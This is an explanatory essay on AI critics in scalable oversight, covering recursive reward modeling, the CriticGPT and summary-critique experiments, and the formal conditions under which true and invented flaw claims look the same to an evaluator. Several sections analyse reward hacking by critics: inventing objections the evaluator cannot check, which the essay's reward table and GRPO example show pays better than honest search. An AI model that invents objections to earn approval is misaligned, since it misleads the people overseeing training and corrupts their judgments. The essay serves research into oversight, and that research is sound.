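# True and invented flaw claims that a human evaluator cannot tell apart

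## How AI critics help people judge AI work

An AI critic is an AI system that points out flaws in another AI system's work. It reports them to a person, or to a weaker model standing in for one, who has to judge answers too long or too technical to assess alone. Researchers proposed such helpers in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and OpenAI trained critics for text summaries in 2022 and for computer code in 2024. The method depends on the person being able to confirm a flaw once it is pointed out, which people can often do even when they could never have found it themselves. When the person cannot confirm it, they cannot tell a true objection from a plausible invented one, but training still rewards the AI systems according to which objections the person believes.

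Critics are meant to improve on an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare a system's answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system toward answers that the reward model scores highly. People don't have to define a good answer or be able to produce one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written largely at DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based the approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They wanted to allow for feats like Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in the program's favour.

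The method is limited by how well the judge can evaluate the work. Leike and colleagues listed tasks whose results an unaided person cannot evaluate, including ones that involve machine code, a large corporate network, or a new gene in an ecosystem, whose effects take a long time to appear. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives more everyday cases. A person reading a large program will probably overlook some of its bugs, and may likewise miss false statements in a long essay. A system that learns from such judges can learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors people regularly miss. This is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how people or programs assign it instead of doing the task well.

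*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of how much people miss. The researchers ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers looked at the answer again with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The gap is large, but the two groups are not quite comparable because the first included only answers that the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted a complaint that was wrong.

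Leike and colleagues called their remedy recursive reward modeling. Developers first train an assistant, A₁, on a task simple enough for people to judge directly. A₁ then helps the user evaluate a more capable system, A₂, during its training. A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. If the final system is to write a fantasy novel, for example, its assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so that the user can rate the book without reading all of it. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing the novel, and most educated people could judge whether an assistant had done it well. Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next system. They also warned that the assistants must together cover every aspect of the task that matters, because a system may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses.

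Researchers have paid particular attention to criticism among the kinds of help an assistant could give, because it directly counters answers that only look good. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when a critic helped them. McAleese and colleagues regarded critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling, and did not know whether it could support later steps.

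### One round of training with a critic

The scheme has three roles. The *policy* is the AI system that people are training and whose answers they judge. The *critic* reports flaws in those answers, and may be the same model as the policy. The *evaluator* is the person, or the weaker model, whose verdict sets the rewards. An *objection* is a critic's claim that an answer has a particular flaw. It is genuine if the answer has the flaw and fabricated if it does not, even if the critic is mistaken rather than lying.

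A round begins with a task. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, the task is to write a Python function that opens a file at a given path only if the file is inside the directory /safedir. The policy, here a version of ChatGPT, responds with code that checks whether the path starts with the name of the safe directory. The code looks sensible, and a busy reviewer might well approve it.

The critic receives both the task and the answer. It quotes the line containing the test and labels the test insecure because a user could bypass it with a symbolic link, which redirects from one location to another, or with a directory of a similar name.

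An evaluator who had never thought of the trick can now test the objection by creating a file at /safedir2/secret, a path that begins with the same characters as the safe directory's path but lies outside that directory. The function opens the file, which confirms the objection, so the evaluator marks the answer down.

That verdict helps set the policy's reward, usually as one of many training examples for a reward model, which then scores far more answers than people could read. The learning algorithm uses the reward to make code of this kind less likely. The critic's reward often depends on the evaluator's opinion of its objection. The policy then produces new answers with new flaws, and the process repeats.

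McAleese and colleagues trained and tested only the critic in this loop. Comparing policies trained with and without a critic's help would have cost too much, so they assumed that reviewers who catch more bugs supply better training data. They noted that this assumption could be wrong, because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce others, and a consistent error in the ratings could make the policy worse.

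### Why confirming a flaw should be easier than finding one

The whole round depends on the evaluator's check. Saunders and colleagues illustrate the assumption behind it with software, where they say it is easier to verify a bug than to find one. Finding a bug means searching the whole program without knowing what to look for, while confirming a reported bug means checking one place for one specific problem.

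Their addition task shows the difference clearly. The policy must add two six-digit numbers, and the critic must name one wrong digit and supply the right one. In their example, the sum is 505,579 + 900,050 and the policy answers 1,505,629. The critic objects that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The evaluator can check this by looking at two columns. In the sixth column, 5 and 9 make 14, which leaves a 4. In the fifth, 0 and 0 make 0, so there is no carry into the sixth. The evaluator can therefore confirm that the digit should be 4 and the policy's answer is wrong without redoing the whole sum.

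The same check also exposes false objections to correct digits. Suppose the critic had instead argued, plausibly but wrongly, that the third digit from the right should be 5 because 5 plus 0 is 5. This ignores the 1 carried from the column to the right, where 7 plus 5 is 12, so the policy's 6 is correct. The evaluator can reject this invented objection with about as little work as it takes to accept the genuine one, and the critic gains nothing by calling correct digits wrong.

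Saunders and colleagues picked the task because it has this property. A short program can grade both the sums and the objections, and in their tests it stood in for a person who can easily judge an objection but not the whole answer. Their other artificial tasks are similar. For instance, the critic can show that a long list is out of alphabetical order just by naming two neighbouring words that are in the wrong order.

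Leike and colleagues express the idea in logical notation, borrowing from earlier work on debate between AI systems. In ordinary reward modeling, the policy looks for an answer x that passes the evaluator's test φ, written ∃x φ(x) ("there exists an x for which φ is true"). With a critic, the answer must pass the test whatever objection y the critic raises, written ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) ("there exists an x for which φ is true for every y"). Critics of critics add further layers, and complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, suggests that each layer widens the range of problems that a judge of fixed ability can oversee. The judge still only has to evaluate φ for the answer and objections presented.

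In the mathematics, that last job is by definition quick and free of error, but for a person it is neither. Saunders and colleagues describe the target as an answer with no *recognisable* critique, so an imaginary flaw counts against the answer if the evaluator takes it for real, but a real flaw doesn't count if the evaluator fails to recognise it.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) takes the assumption further by having a weak model criticise a stronger model's answers. The stronger model then learns to produce the answers it could give with the critique when it no longer has one. Its performance on reasoning and alignment benchmarks rose over successive rounds, which fits the paper's premise that criticising an answer is easier than judging the whole of it.

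Proponents have named exceptions to the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Judging whether "yes" is the correct answer to a yes-or-no question can take as much work as answering it, though Leike and colleagues expected judging to be easier again once the user also asks for an explanation. Saunders and colleagues raised a harder case. A plan for dealing with climate change may depend on difficult questions in economics, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. In that case, splitting up the evaluation never produces a part that is simpler than the whole.

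### Where the check runs out

Some objections to code are already much harder to settle than the one about /safedir. The reviewers McAleese and colleagues hired had a median of five years' experience with Python, took around fifty minutes to write a critique, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still sometimes lacked knowledge that a task required, such as how a particular software library works. The researchers expected such reviewers to struggle with critiques that make obscure claims. They also found that their AI critics invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than human reviewers did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still gives invented problems as a reason critics are imperfect aids.

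The difficulty is greatest with long mathematical proofs. Suppose the policy has written a proof of several hundred pages and the critic reports a gap that only a specialist could follow. Human mathematicians faced a similar case in 2018, when Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix objected to Shinichi Mochizuki's proposed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that they placed the flaw near the end of the proof of one corollary, in the third of Mochizuki's four papers.

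That is nearly as precise as naming the sixth digit from the right, but it did not settle the dispute. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argued that Mochizuki had failed to prove that certain mathematical structures exist in more than one version, as the proof requires, and that Scholze and Stix had noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that such versions cannot exist. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, specialists were still divided in August 2026. A reader needs only two columns to check the disputed digit in the addition task, but has to understand the theory behind the disputed corollary to check it, so telling an outsider exactly where to look hardly helps.

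What an evaluator can judge also depends on tools, as two proofs released on 20 November 2026 illustrate. Both concern the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which the mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining for months. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems in the draft, which they had found with the help of AI models. A number theorist can work through such reports one at a time, but other readers have no means of telling a real gap from a model's misreading.

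The other proof, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic made with the AI model Claude, is far less readable. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and would fill some 60,000 pages in prose. Yet the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed within a day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. If a critic alleged a gap in one of its steps, an evaluator could settle the question by running the checker, without following the argument. Some objections would still need an expert. Johan Commelin, who directs the initiative behind the library, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* in October 2026 that people have to read the Lean code to establish that the formal statement matches the intended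 theorem.

Human evaluators can run short of time as well as knowledge. That same month OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers at once, and within days it withdrew three over a misplaced minus sign, a flaw that a specialist can confirm quickly once somebody has found it. Of the rest, one algebraic topologist told Quanta Magazine that "we simply don't have the resources to correct the record." Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had temporarily stopped accepting error reports on his books because readers with language models could produce them faster than he could check them, though many of the reports may have been easy to check individually.

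An objection is *checkable* if the evaluator can settle whether it is true with the time, tools and knowledge available, and *uncheckable* otherwise. Checkability therefore depends on the evaluator and the budget as well as the objection. A gap in a proof that a number theorist can confirm in an afternoon is uncheckable for a contractor with fifty minutes. During training, the evaluator must give a verdict anyway, and that verdict sets the policy's reward, and often the critic's, even if it rests on little more than how convincing the objection sounded.

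## What it means for two objections to be indistinguishable

An evaluator who cannot settle whether an objection is true may still guess better than chance. For instance, invented objections to a proof might often cite lemmas that don't exist, and a reader could spot these by looking the lemmas up, without following any of the mathematics. Genuine and fabricated objections are *indistinguishable* to an evaluator only if everything the evaluator can observe, including the results of every check the budget allows, occurs with the same probabilities for both.

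In symbols, o is one complete set of observations: the task, the answer, the wording of the objection and the outcome of any tests the evaluator ran. P(o) is the probability of observing o when the objection is genuine, and Q(o) is the probability of observing it when the objection is fabricated. The two are indistinguishable if P(o) = Q(o) for every o, so that the likelihood ratio P(o)/Q(o) is always 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, says how the ratio affects the odds that an objection is genuine:

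odds after looking = odds before looking × P(o)/Q(o)

If the ratio is 1, reading an objection should not change the evaluator's confidence that it is genuine, and that confidence need not be 50%. An evaluator who knows that three quarters of a critic's objections are genuine should be 75% confident in each one both before and after reading it.

Here, what an evaluator can "observe" includes only what they can work out within their time budget. This limit is necessary because the text of a proof determines whether an objection to it is true, so a reader with unlimited time could tell genuine objections from invented ones using the text alone. Cryptographers rely on a similar restriction. Someone with unlimited computing power could tell a well-encrypted message from random noise, but it looks like noise to everyone else.

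*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) formalises the related idea of a checkable objection. Critics must supply a *witness*, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier can check against a short excerpt of the answer. The verifier, who has a fixed budget, then marks the objection as upheld, rejected or unresolved. Uncheckable objections come back unresolved, but a verifier with a good hunch may still be able to tell them from fabricated ones.

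### How well an evaluator can guess

In practice, P and Q will rarely match exactly. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the *total variation distance*, TV = ½ Σ|P(o) − Q(o)|, which runs from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they never overlap. Suppose the evaluator can only check whether the lemma an objection cites exists, and it does for 90% of genuine objections and 60% of fabricated ones. The probabilities of "exists" and "doesn't exist" each differ by 0.3, so TV = ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

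The total variation distance (TV) limits how often any evaluator can be right. An evaluator accepts some fraction t of the genuine objections and some fraction f of the fabricated ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it is right with probability ½t + ½(1 − f), which equals ½ + ½(t − f). Tulsiani (2025) proves in the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* that t − f cannot exceed TV, so accuracy is at most (1 + TV)/2. In the lemma example the limit is 65%, and the evaluator reaches it by accepting an objection exactly when its lemma exists.

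The condition of even odds matters because if 90% of a critic's objections were genuine, an evaluator who accepted all of them would be right 90% of the time without distinguishing genuine objections from invented ones.

General scepticism doesn't raise the limit either, because a stricter evaluator tends to accept fewer objections of both sorts. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, observed something similar in language models that had to combine conflicting sources, one of which sometimes reported statistics that its study could not have produced. They scored how far a model's estimate moved from the other sources' average (0) to that source's figure (1). A prompt that listed the exact statistical checks to make lowered the score of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 from 0.64 to 0.19 when the statistics were impossible, but also from 0.72 to 0.42 when they were valid. Pradhan and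 Goley call this blanket scepticism. Sonnet did become somewhat more discerning, since the gap between the two scores grew from 0.08 to 0.23, but most of the drop in trust applied to valid and impossible statistics alike.

The distance between two things also depends on who is comparing them. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,858 pairs of experiment plans. Each pair held a plan from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with one methodological flaw added, and the models had to pick the sounder plan. Every pair appeared in both orders, so guessing would score 50%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time, which by the formula requires a distance of at least 0.32. The strongest models were right 86 to 88% of the time, which requires at least 0.72. All the models read the same plans and differed only in what they could get out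 of the text.

Small differences between genuine and fabricated objections add up over a batch that is all one or all the other. Tulsiani shows for the equivalent problem with coins that telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability ½ + ε, and being right at least 90% of the time about each, takes at least 8/(25ε²) tosses. If a phrase appeared in 50% of genuine objections and 55% of fabricated ones, an evaluator who knew that a batch was all genuine or all fabricated would need at least 128 objections to tell which with that accuracy. In a mixed batch, where each objection must be judged separately, the phrase would raise accuracy only to 52.5% if both kinds were equally likely. If the two distributions were exactly equal, no number of objections would be enough to tell them apart.

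### What the act of objecting reveals

So far the evaluator has been trying to tell one objection from another. The evaluator can also learn something from whether the critic objected at all, even when the content of the objection is uninformative.

Suppose that 30% of a policy's answers have a deep flaw, which the evaluator could not confirm even if the critic pointed to it. The critic objects to 80% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones, and all its objections look equally convincing. Out of 1,000 answers, it objects to 240 of the 300 flawed ones and 70 of the 700 sound ones. An objection therefore raises the probability that an answer is flawed from 30% to about 77% (240 of 310), because the critic is eight times as likely to object to a flawed answer as to a sound one. The lack of an objection is informative too, since only 60 of the 690 answers that the critic doesn't object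 to are flawed, or about 9%.

If the evaluator rejected every answer the critic objects to and accepted the rest, 130 of 1,000 verdicts would be wrong, with 70 sound answers rejected and 60 flawed ones accepted. Accepting everything would produce 300 wrong verdicts. But the evaluator still could not tell which of the 310 objections were false. If the critic always names the right flaw when it objects to a flawed answer, each objection has a 77% chance of being genuine, and reading it closely does not change that figure. If the critic sometimes detects that an answer is flawed but names the wrong flaw, the chance that the answer is flawed is still 77%, but the chance that the objection is genuine is lower.

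Now suppose that the critic objects to all 1,000 answers. Only 300 of them are flawed, so an objection leaves the probability of a flaw at 30%. Each objection may be as well written as before and no harder to check. But the gap between how often the critic objects to flawed answers and how often it objects to sound ones has fallen from 70 percentage points to zero. Training can push a critic toward objecting to everything if the critic earns a reward whenever the evaluator believes an objection and nothing for staying silent.

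An objection can therefore be easy to check even when the critic is uninformative, or uncheckable even when the critic is informative. When Pradhan and Goley asked six models to review a statistical claim on its own, all six criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so an objection alone was no evidence of a flaw. The specific fault a model named could still be useful. In one scenario, a claim about customer retention came with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, which is too narrow for its sample of 2,400. All six models identified this fault in at least 95% of their reviews, and a reader can confirm it with the textbook formula, which gives a width of about 3.5 points for a retention rate of 75%. In a marketing scenario, the p-value (a measure of how surprising a result would be if only chance were at work) was lower than the study's method could produce.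 No model identified this fault in more than 23% of its reviews. Because the models objected to every claim, a reader who couldn't work out the lowest possible p-value would have had no way to tell whether such an objection was right.

A critic can also become uninformative during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report that their critic soon won on almost all prompts when it had no word limit. They measure how well a judge's verdicts match the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for verdicts that always match the truth and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to it. If the evaluator in the example rejected exactly the answers that the first critic objected to, its verdicts would score about 0.69. If it followed the same rule with a critic that always objects, its verdicts would score 0 by convention.

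*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives some evidence of how useful a critic's bare agreement or disagreement can be. Its critics could agree or disagree with a proposed solution to a coding or logic problem. Almost all of the benefit to the judge came from the critic's opening stance, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. When judges benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. But those judges treated the critic's stance as a claim to test, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have gained from the stance alone.

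To rely on the 77% figure, an evaluator has to know how often the critic objects to flawed answers and how often it objects to sound ones. The evaluator can't learn these rates from the objections themselves, so someone has to measure them on answers whose flaws are already known, or infer them from cues outside the objection.

### Hard cases

Many objections combine claims an evaluator can check with claims they can't. A critic might write that step 12 of a proof is unjustified and false. Anyone can see that the justification is missing, but perhaps only a specialist can tell whether the step is false, so the definition has to apply to each claim separately. The missing justification is evidence of a false step if false steps lack justification more often than true ones do. But it is only weak evidence if a critic can find an unjustified but true step in almost any proof.

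Scoring rules differ in how they treat such mixtures. McAleese and colleagues had reviewers rate separately whether a critique caught a known bug and whether it contained an invented or trivial one. In the protocol of Marro and colleagues, a critic wins if the adjudicators uphold at least one material error, so adding an invented flaw to a real one usually brings no penalty. The critic can also win on the missing justification alone, because the protocol counts it against an answer if nobody can verify a critical step within the budget.

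An honest mistake counts as a fabricated objection. If a critic misreads a line and reports a gap in good faith, the evaluator may see exactly what they would see if the critic had invented the gap. Motive can still affect the probabilities, because an honest mistake hasn't been shaped to look true and so may leave more clues than an invention that training has selected for being believed. A critic that makes honest mistakes can also be very useful, as in the example, where all 70 false objections could be honest mistakes.

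Some objections are true but hardly matter. In one sample that Saunders and colleagues published, the model's summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights called property rights and religious freedom "foremost principals". The critic pointed out that the word should be "principles", and a reviewer marked the comment as helpful. The objection is valid and easy to check in a dictionary, but it doesn't affect whether the summary reports Pompeo's views correctly. The harder case is a flaw that the evaluator can confirm without being able to tell how serious it is. For example, an evaluator may see that a proof has a gap but be unable to tell whether an expert could fill it in one line or whether it ruins the whole proof.

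An objection may also become checkable later, for example when an experiment finishes next year. If the evaluator has to give a verdict today, the objection is uncheckable for that purpose, because only today's observations count. Marro and colleagues account for this by treating an answer as correct only relative to particular critics, a particular verifier and a particular budget. They expect some answers that survive today's critics to fail against later ones.

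People may be able to check a flaw even if nobody has discovered it yet. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that no human knows about. People who label code as safe or unsafe would all miss it, and a model trained on their labels would learn to miss it too. But if a critic explained the vulnerability, the labelers might be able to confirm it straight away.

### Breaking the symmetry with known flaws

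Researchers who study critics can run into the evaluator's problem themselves. In the summary experiments, reviewers found something to criticise in 54% of model-written summaries without the critic's help and 78% with it, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The critic may have shown them real flaws they had overlooked or persuaded them of flaws that weren't there, and the figures would look the same either way.

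Reviewers who see many critiques will sometimes accept an invalid one by mistake. Saunders and colleagues write that they had no way to tell a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a valid answer, and they list among their limitations that "misleading critiques of good outputs may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor outputs".

To break this symmetry, the researchers used summaries with known flaws. They had asked contractors to write summaries that were clearly wrong but would take readers a long time to recognise as wrong. A summary might contradict a detail buried in the text or leave out something important. The contractors also wrote down the intended criticism, usually one per summary. Other reviewers then criticised the summaries, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques. The contractors who wrote the summaries checked whether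 the reviewers had found the intended flaw and judged whether each new criticism was valid.

Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critic's help. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 18-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The summary writers judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the critic's help did not noticeably lower the average quality of what reviewers wrote.

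But it had raised the number of criticisms, including invalid ones. Valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which together with the percentages implies that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. A training process that lowered an answer's reward for every accepted criticism would have acted on more invalid ones than before.

The finding about intended flaws is the most secure, because the person checking had put the flaw there. For the other criticisms, the summary writers could give only an opinion, although a better-informed one than the reviewers'. The task was also fairly easy and took people at most about ten minutes, so a careful reviewer could probably have settled most objections by reading the passage. The critic helped people notice flaws they could have confirmed but tended to overlook, which is a more favourable situation than one where they cannot confirm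 the flaw at all.

McAleese and colleagues later used known flaws to train critics as well as to test them. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. With the description, reviewers could check whether a critique had caught the bug, and they agreed more about which critiques were better. Critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse in automated tests. But the inserted bugs were not typical of ChatGPT's own mistakes, because they were harder for people to spot and, on average, more severe than the natural errors that reviewers had already caught.

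The method needs someone who knows which objections are genuine, and inserting a flaw provides only part of that knowledge. A contractor who has inserted a bug knows that an objection naming that bug is genuine, but not that an objection naming a different bug is fabricated, because the code may already have had other bugs. Somebody would have to know that the rest of the code was sound, which is the judgment people needed help with.

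Even the inserted flaws can be doubtful. Ebadian and colleagues created theirs with an automated pipeline that typically changed only about 2% of a plan's text and discarded pairs that failed a series of checks. Judgments of a sample by people with graduate training in computer science or machine learning implied that about 86% of the pairs were valid. On the remaining pairs, roughly one in seven, a model that disagrees with the answer key may not be wrong.

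## What a critic learns when it is paid for being believed

Training the critic requires a reward for every objection, but most objections have no known flaw to compare them with. The simplest rule gives the critic one point if the evaluator accepts the objection and zero if the evaluator rejects it. Accepting an objection means believing it and marking the answer down. The critic's average reward per objection is then its *acceptance probability*.

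Let a(o) be the probability that the evaluator accepts an objection after making the observations o. With P(o) and Q(o) as before, for genuine and fabricated objections, the average rewards are:

genuine objection: t = Σ P(o) a(o)

fabricated objection: f = Σ Q(o) a(o)

An objection's truth can affect these sums only if P and Q differ. If the two kinds of objection are indistinguishable, P and Q are the same, so t = f whatever rule the evaluator follows. A more suspicious or more trusting evaluator changes both rewards by the same amount. If P and Q differ slightly, t − f is at most the total variation distance between them.

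Even when genuine and invented objections earn the same reward, the critic has an incentive to invent them. It can invent an objection to any answer, but to raise a genuine one it has to find a flaw, which takes effort and fails whenever the answer is sound or the flaw is too well hidden.

### Honest search against invention

Suppose that a search finds a real flaw in 20% of answers. If objections are checkable, the evaluator accepts 95% of real ones and 5% of invented ones. If they are uncheckable, the evaluator accepts 60% of both. A critic that searches every answer and stays silent when it finds nothing receives an average reward of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 per answer in the checkable case and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 in the uncheckable case. The table compares this strategy with two others.

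| What the critic does | Reward per answer, checkable | Reward per answer, uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, and objects only if it finds a flaw | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Invents an objection to every answer | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Searches, and invents an objection if it finds nothing | 0.23 | 0.60 |

When nobody can check the objections, a critic that invents one every time earns five times as much as one that searches honestly. Improving the critic doesn't reverse this, because even one that found a real flaw in every answer would earn only 0.60, the same as one that invented every objection without looking. A critic could therefore lose its ability to search without earning any less.

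An evaluator who is only modestly able to tell genuine objections from fabricated ones doesn't help much either. If honest search finds a genuine flaw in 20% of answers, it earns more reward than constant invention only when the evaluator accepts genuine objections more than five times as often as fabricated ones. The evaluator who checks only whether a cited lemma exists accepts 90% of genuine objections and 60% of fabricated ones, so honest search earns an average of 0.18 per answer and invention earns 0.60.

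The last row of the table shows a weakness that remains even when objections are easy to check. If there is no penalty for a rejected objection, a critic that has found no flaw may as well invent one, since one in twenty will be accepted. People who report software flaws for money can face a similar incentive. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl's lead developer recalls that complaints about low-quality AI-generated reports came first, and then the project closed the bounty. Since about March 2026 the problem has been what the developer calls "high quality chaos". The change in quality fits a rise in the share of searches that find a real flaw, which makes honest reporting more rewarding as long as somebody can check the reports.

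A critic can learn to invent flaws without planning to deceive anyone. One common learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several critiques of the same answer and makes those with above-average reward for the group more likely in future. Suppose it samples eight critiques of a sound proof. Four report no problem and get no reward, while four allege gaps that the evaluator cannot check and get an average reward of 0.6. The group's average is 0.3, so the algorithm makes alleging gaps more likely, although reporting no problem was correct. The calculation would be the same for a flawed proof. How quickly the critic learns to invent flaws depends on the starting model, because the algorithm can only reinforce critiques that the model sometimes produces, and a model that is already honest may seldom invent a flaw.

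### Why a penalty for rejected objections does not separate them

An obvious fix is to deduct k points from the critic's score for each objection the evaluator rejects. An objection with acceptance probability p then earns p − (1 − p)k on average, which is positive only if k is below p/(1 − p). A critic that scores zero for staying silent should object only in that case.

The penalty k works very well when objections can be checked. The expected reward for a fabricated objection turns negative once k exceeds 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, while the expected reward for a genuine one stays positive until k reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19. Between those values, the critic does best by reporting the flaws it finds and otherwise saying nothing. At k = 1, for instance, the expected reward is 0.9 for a genuine objection and -0.9 for a fabricated one.

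When objections can't be checked, the average reward for true and invented objections alike falls to zero at k = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. At k = 1, every objection earns 0.2 on average, so a critic that always invents one earns 0.20 per answer, while a critic that searches honestly earns 0.04. At k = 2, every objection loses 0.2 on average, so the critic does best to report nothing, even when it has found a serious flaw. Changing k can produce a critic that always objects or one that never does, but no value of k produces one that raises only genuine objections.

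If the evaluator can tell true claims from invented ones slightly better than chance, a narrow range of penalties deters invented claims without deterring true ones. With acceptance rates of 65% for true claims and 55% for invented ones, that range is about 1.2 to 1.9. The designer would have to know both rates to choose a penalty in this range, and training changes them. A critic can revise an invented claim until it is as convincing as possible, but a true claim has to match the actual flaw. If training raised the acceptance rate of invented claims to 70% while that of true claims stayed at 60%, a penalty of 2 would deter true claims but not invented ones. To avoid this, the penalty has to depend on something other than the evaluator's opinion, such as an occasional expert audit.

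### Paying for critiques that people rate as helpful

Developers can also ask people to rate critiques. A rating can reflect more than whether the evaluator believed a single claim, since the evaluator can score a critique higher for finding a serious bug and lower for padding the list with trivial ones. OpenAI used ratings to train CriticGPT, the code critic that McAleese and colleagues described in 2024.

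Hired programmers compared critiques of the same code, four at a time. They rated, on scales from 1 to 7, whether each critique caught a particular bug, missed any severe problem, or contained a trivial complaint or a "fake problem". They also rated how good it was overall compared with the other three. Their instructions told them to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise. The researchers then used the overall rankings to train the critic by RLHF.

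A rater who recognises a fake problem can penalise it, but one who doesn't may reward it as a good catch. On the question about fake problems, 4 meant "I'm unsure", which is the score a careful rater would choose for an objection they couldn't check. This can happen with only a few lines of code. In one published sample, CriticGPT complained that a short encryption program imported a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and that it threw away the tag that lets a recipient detect tampering. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the critic's comments is an invented bug, but don't say which. A reader who knows some encryption can see from the code that the complaint about the tag is sound. Judging the other complaint requires knowing how the library's developers named their packages.

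The researchers had the programmers insert bugs into the code before rating critiques of it, partly because they worried about obscure claims and about style influencing which critiques raters preferred. To make the bugs subtle, they asked each programmer to confirm that an existing critic missed the new bug in at least one of three attempts.

In terms of the derivation, an inserted bug separates P from Q only for the objection that names it. Raters agreed far more on whether a critique named the bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed when comparing the overall quality of critiques of ordinary low-rated code. McAleese and colleagues suspected that this disagreement produced a poorer reward model, which would explain why critics trained without inserted bugs did so much worse. GPT-4 produced the ratings behind that result, so the evidence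 is weaker than human ratings would provide.

If a critique contains the known bug and three doubtful claims, the rater can confirm the bug but still has to guess about the other three. McAleese and colleagues found that critics were more likely to catch a bug when they made more claims, and that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. A rule that strongly rewards catching the bug can therefore favour long lists of claims.

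The researchers built a search procedure to adjust the balance between completeness and accuracy in a critique. It generates 28 versions, adds a bonus to each version's reward model score for every passage it comments on, and picks the version with the highest total. A larger bonus produces a more complete critique with more spurious claims. They did not know which bonus size would give the best training data.

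Even so, CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints substantially less often than ChatGPT did, though still much more often than people. Before the search procedure lengthened its critiques, it also made fewer false claims but missed more problems. Rewarding CriticGPT for rated helpfulness therefore did not make it invent flaws without limit. The raters were experienced and the programs were short, so they could probably recognise many false claims, which would have worked like the penalty in the checkable case.

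The critics did less well in an experiment with harder code. Reviewers saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic gave no significant help. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critics themselves could not find the bugs, since it had taken many attempts to produce solutions this hard to tell apart. A critic can therefore earn good ratings for its critiques of ordinary code and still not significantly help reviewers choose between two hard solutions.

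OpenAI's later work put more weight on avoiding false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described a code reviewer that should raise a possible bug only if doing so is worth the reader's time. They write the value of raising it as:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here each C is a loss, which can be measured in minutes. Suppose an unreported bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a report takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The report is then worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. We can't estimate that chance from an evaluator's acceptance rate when nobody can check the report. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This acceptance rate is good evidence of usefulness to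 the extent that programmers checked the comments before acting on them.

### Paying for the right verdict

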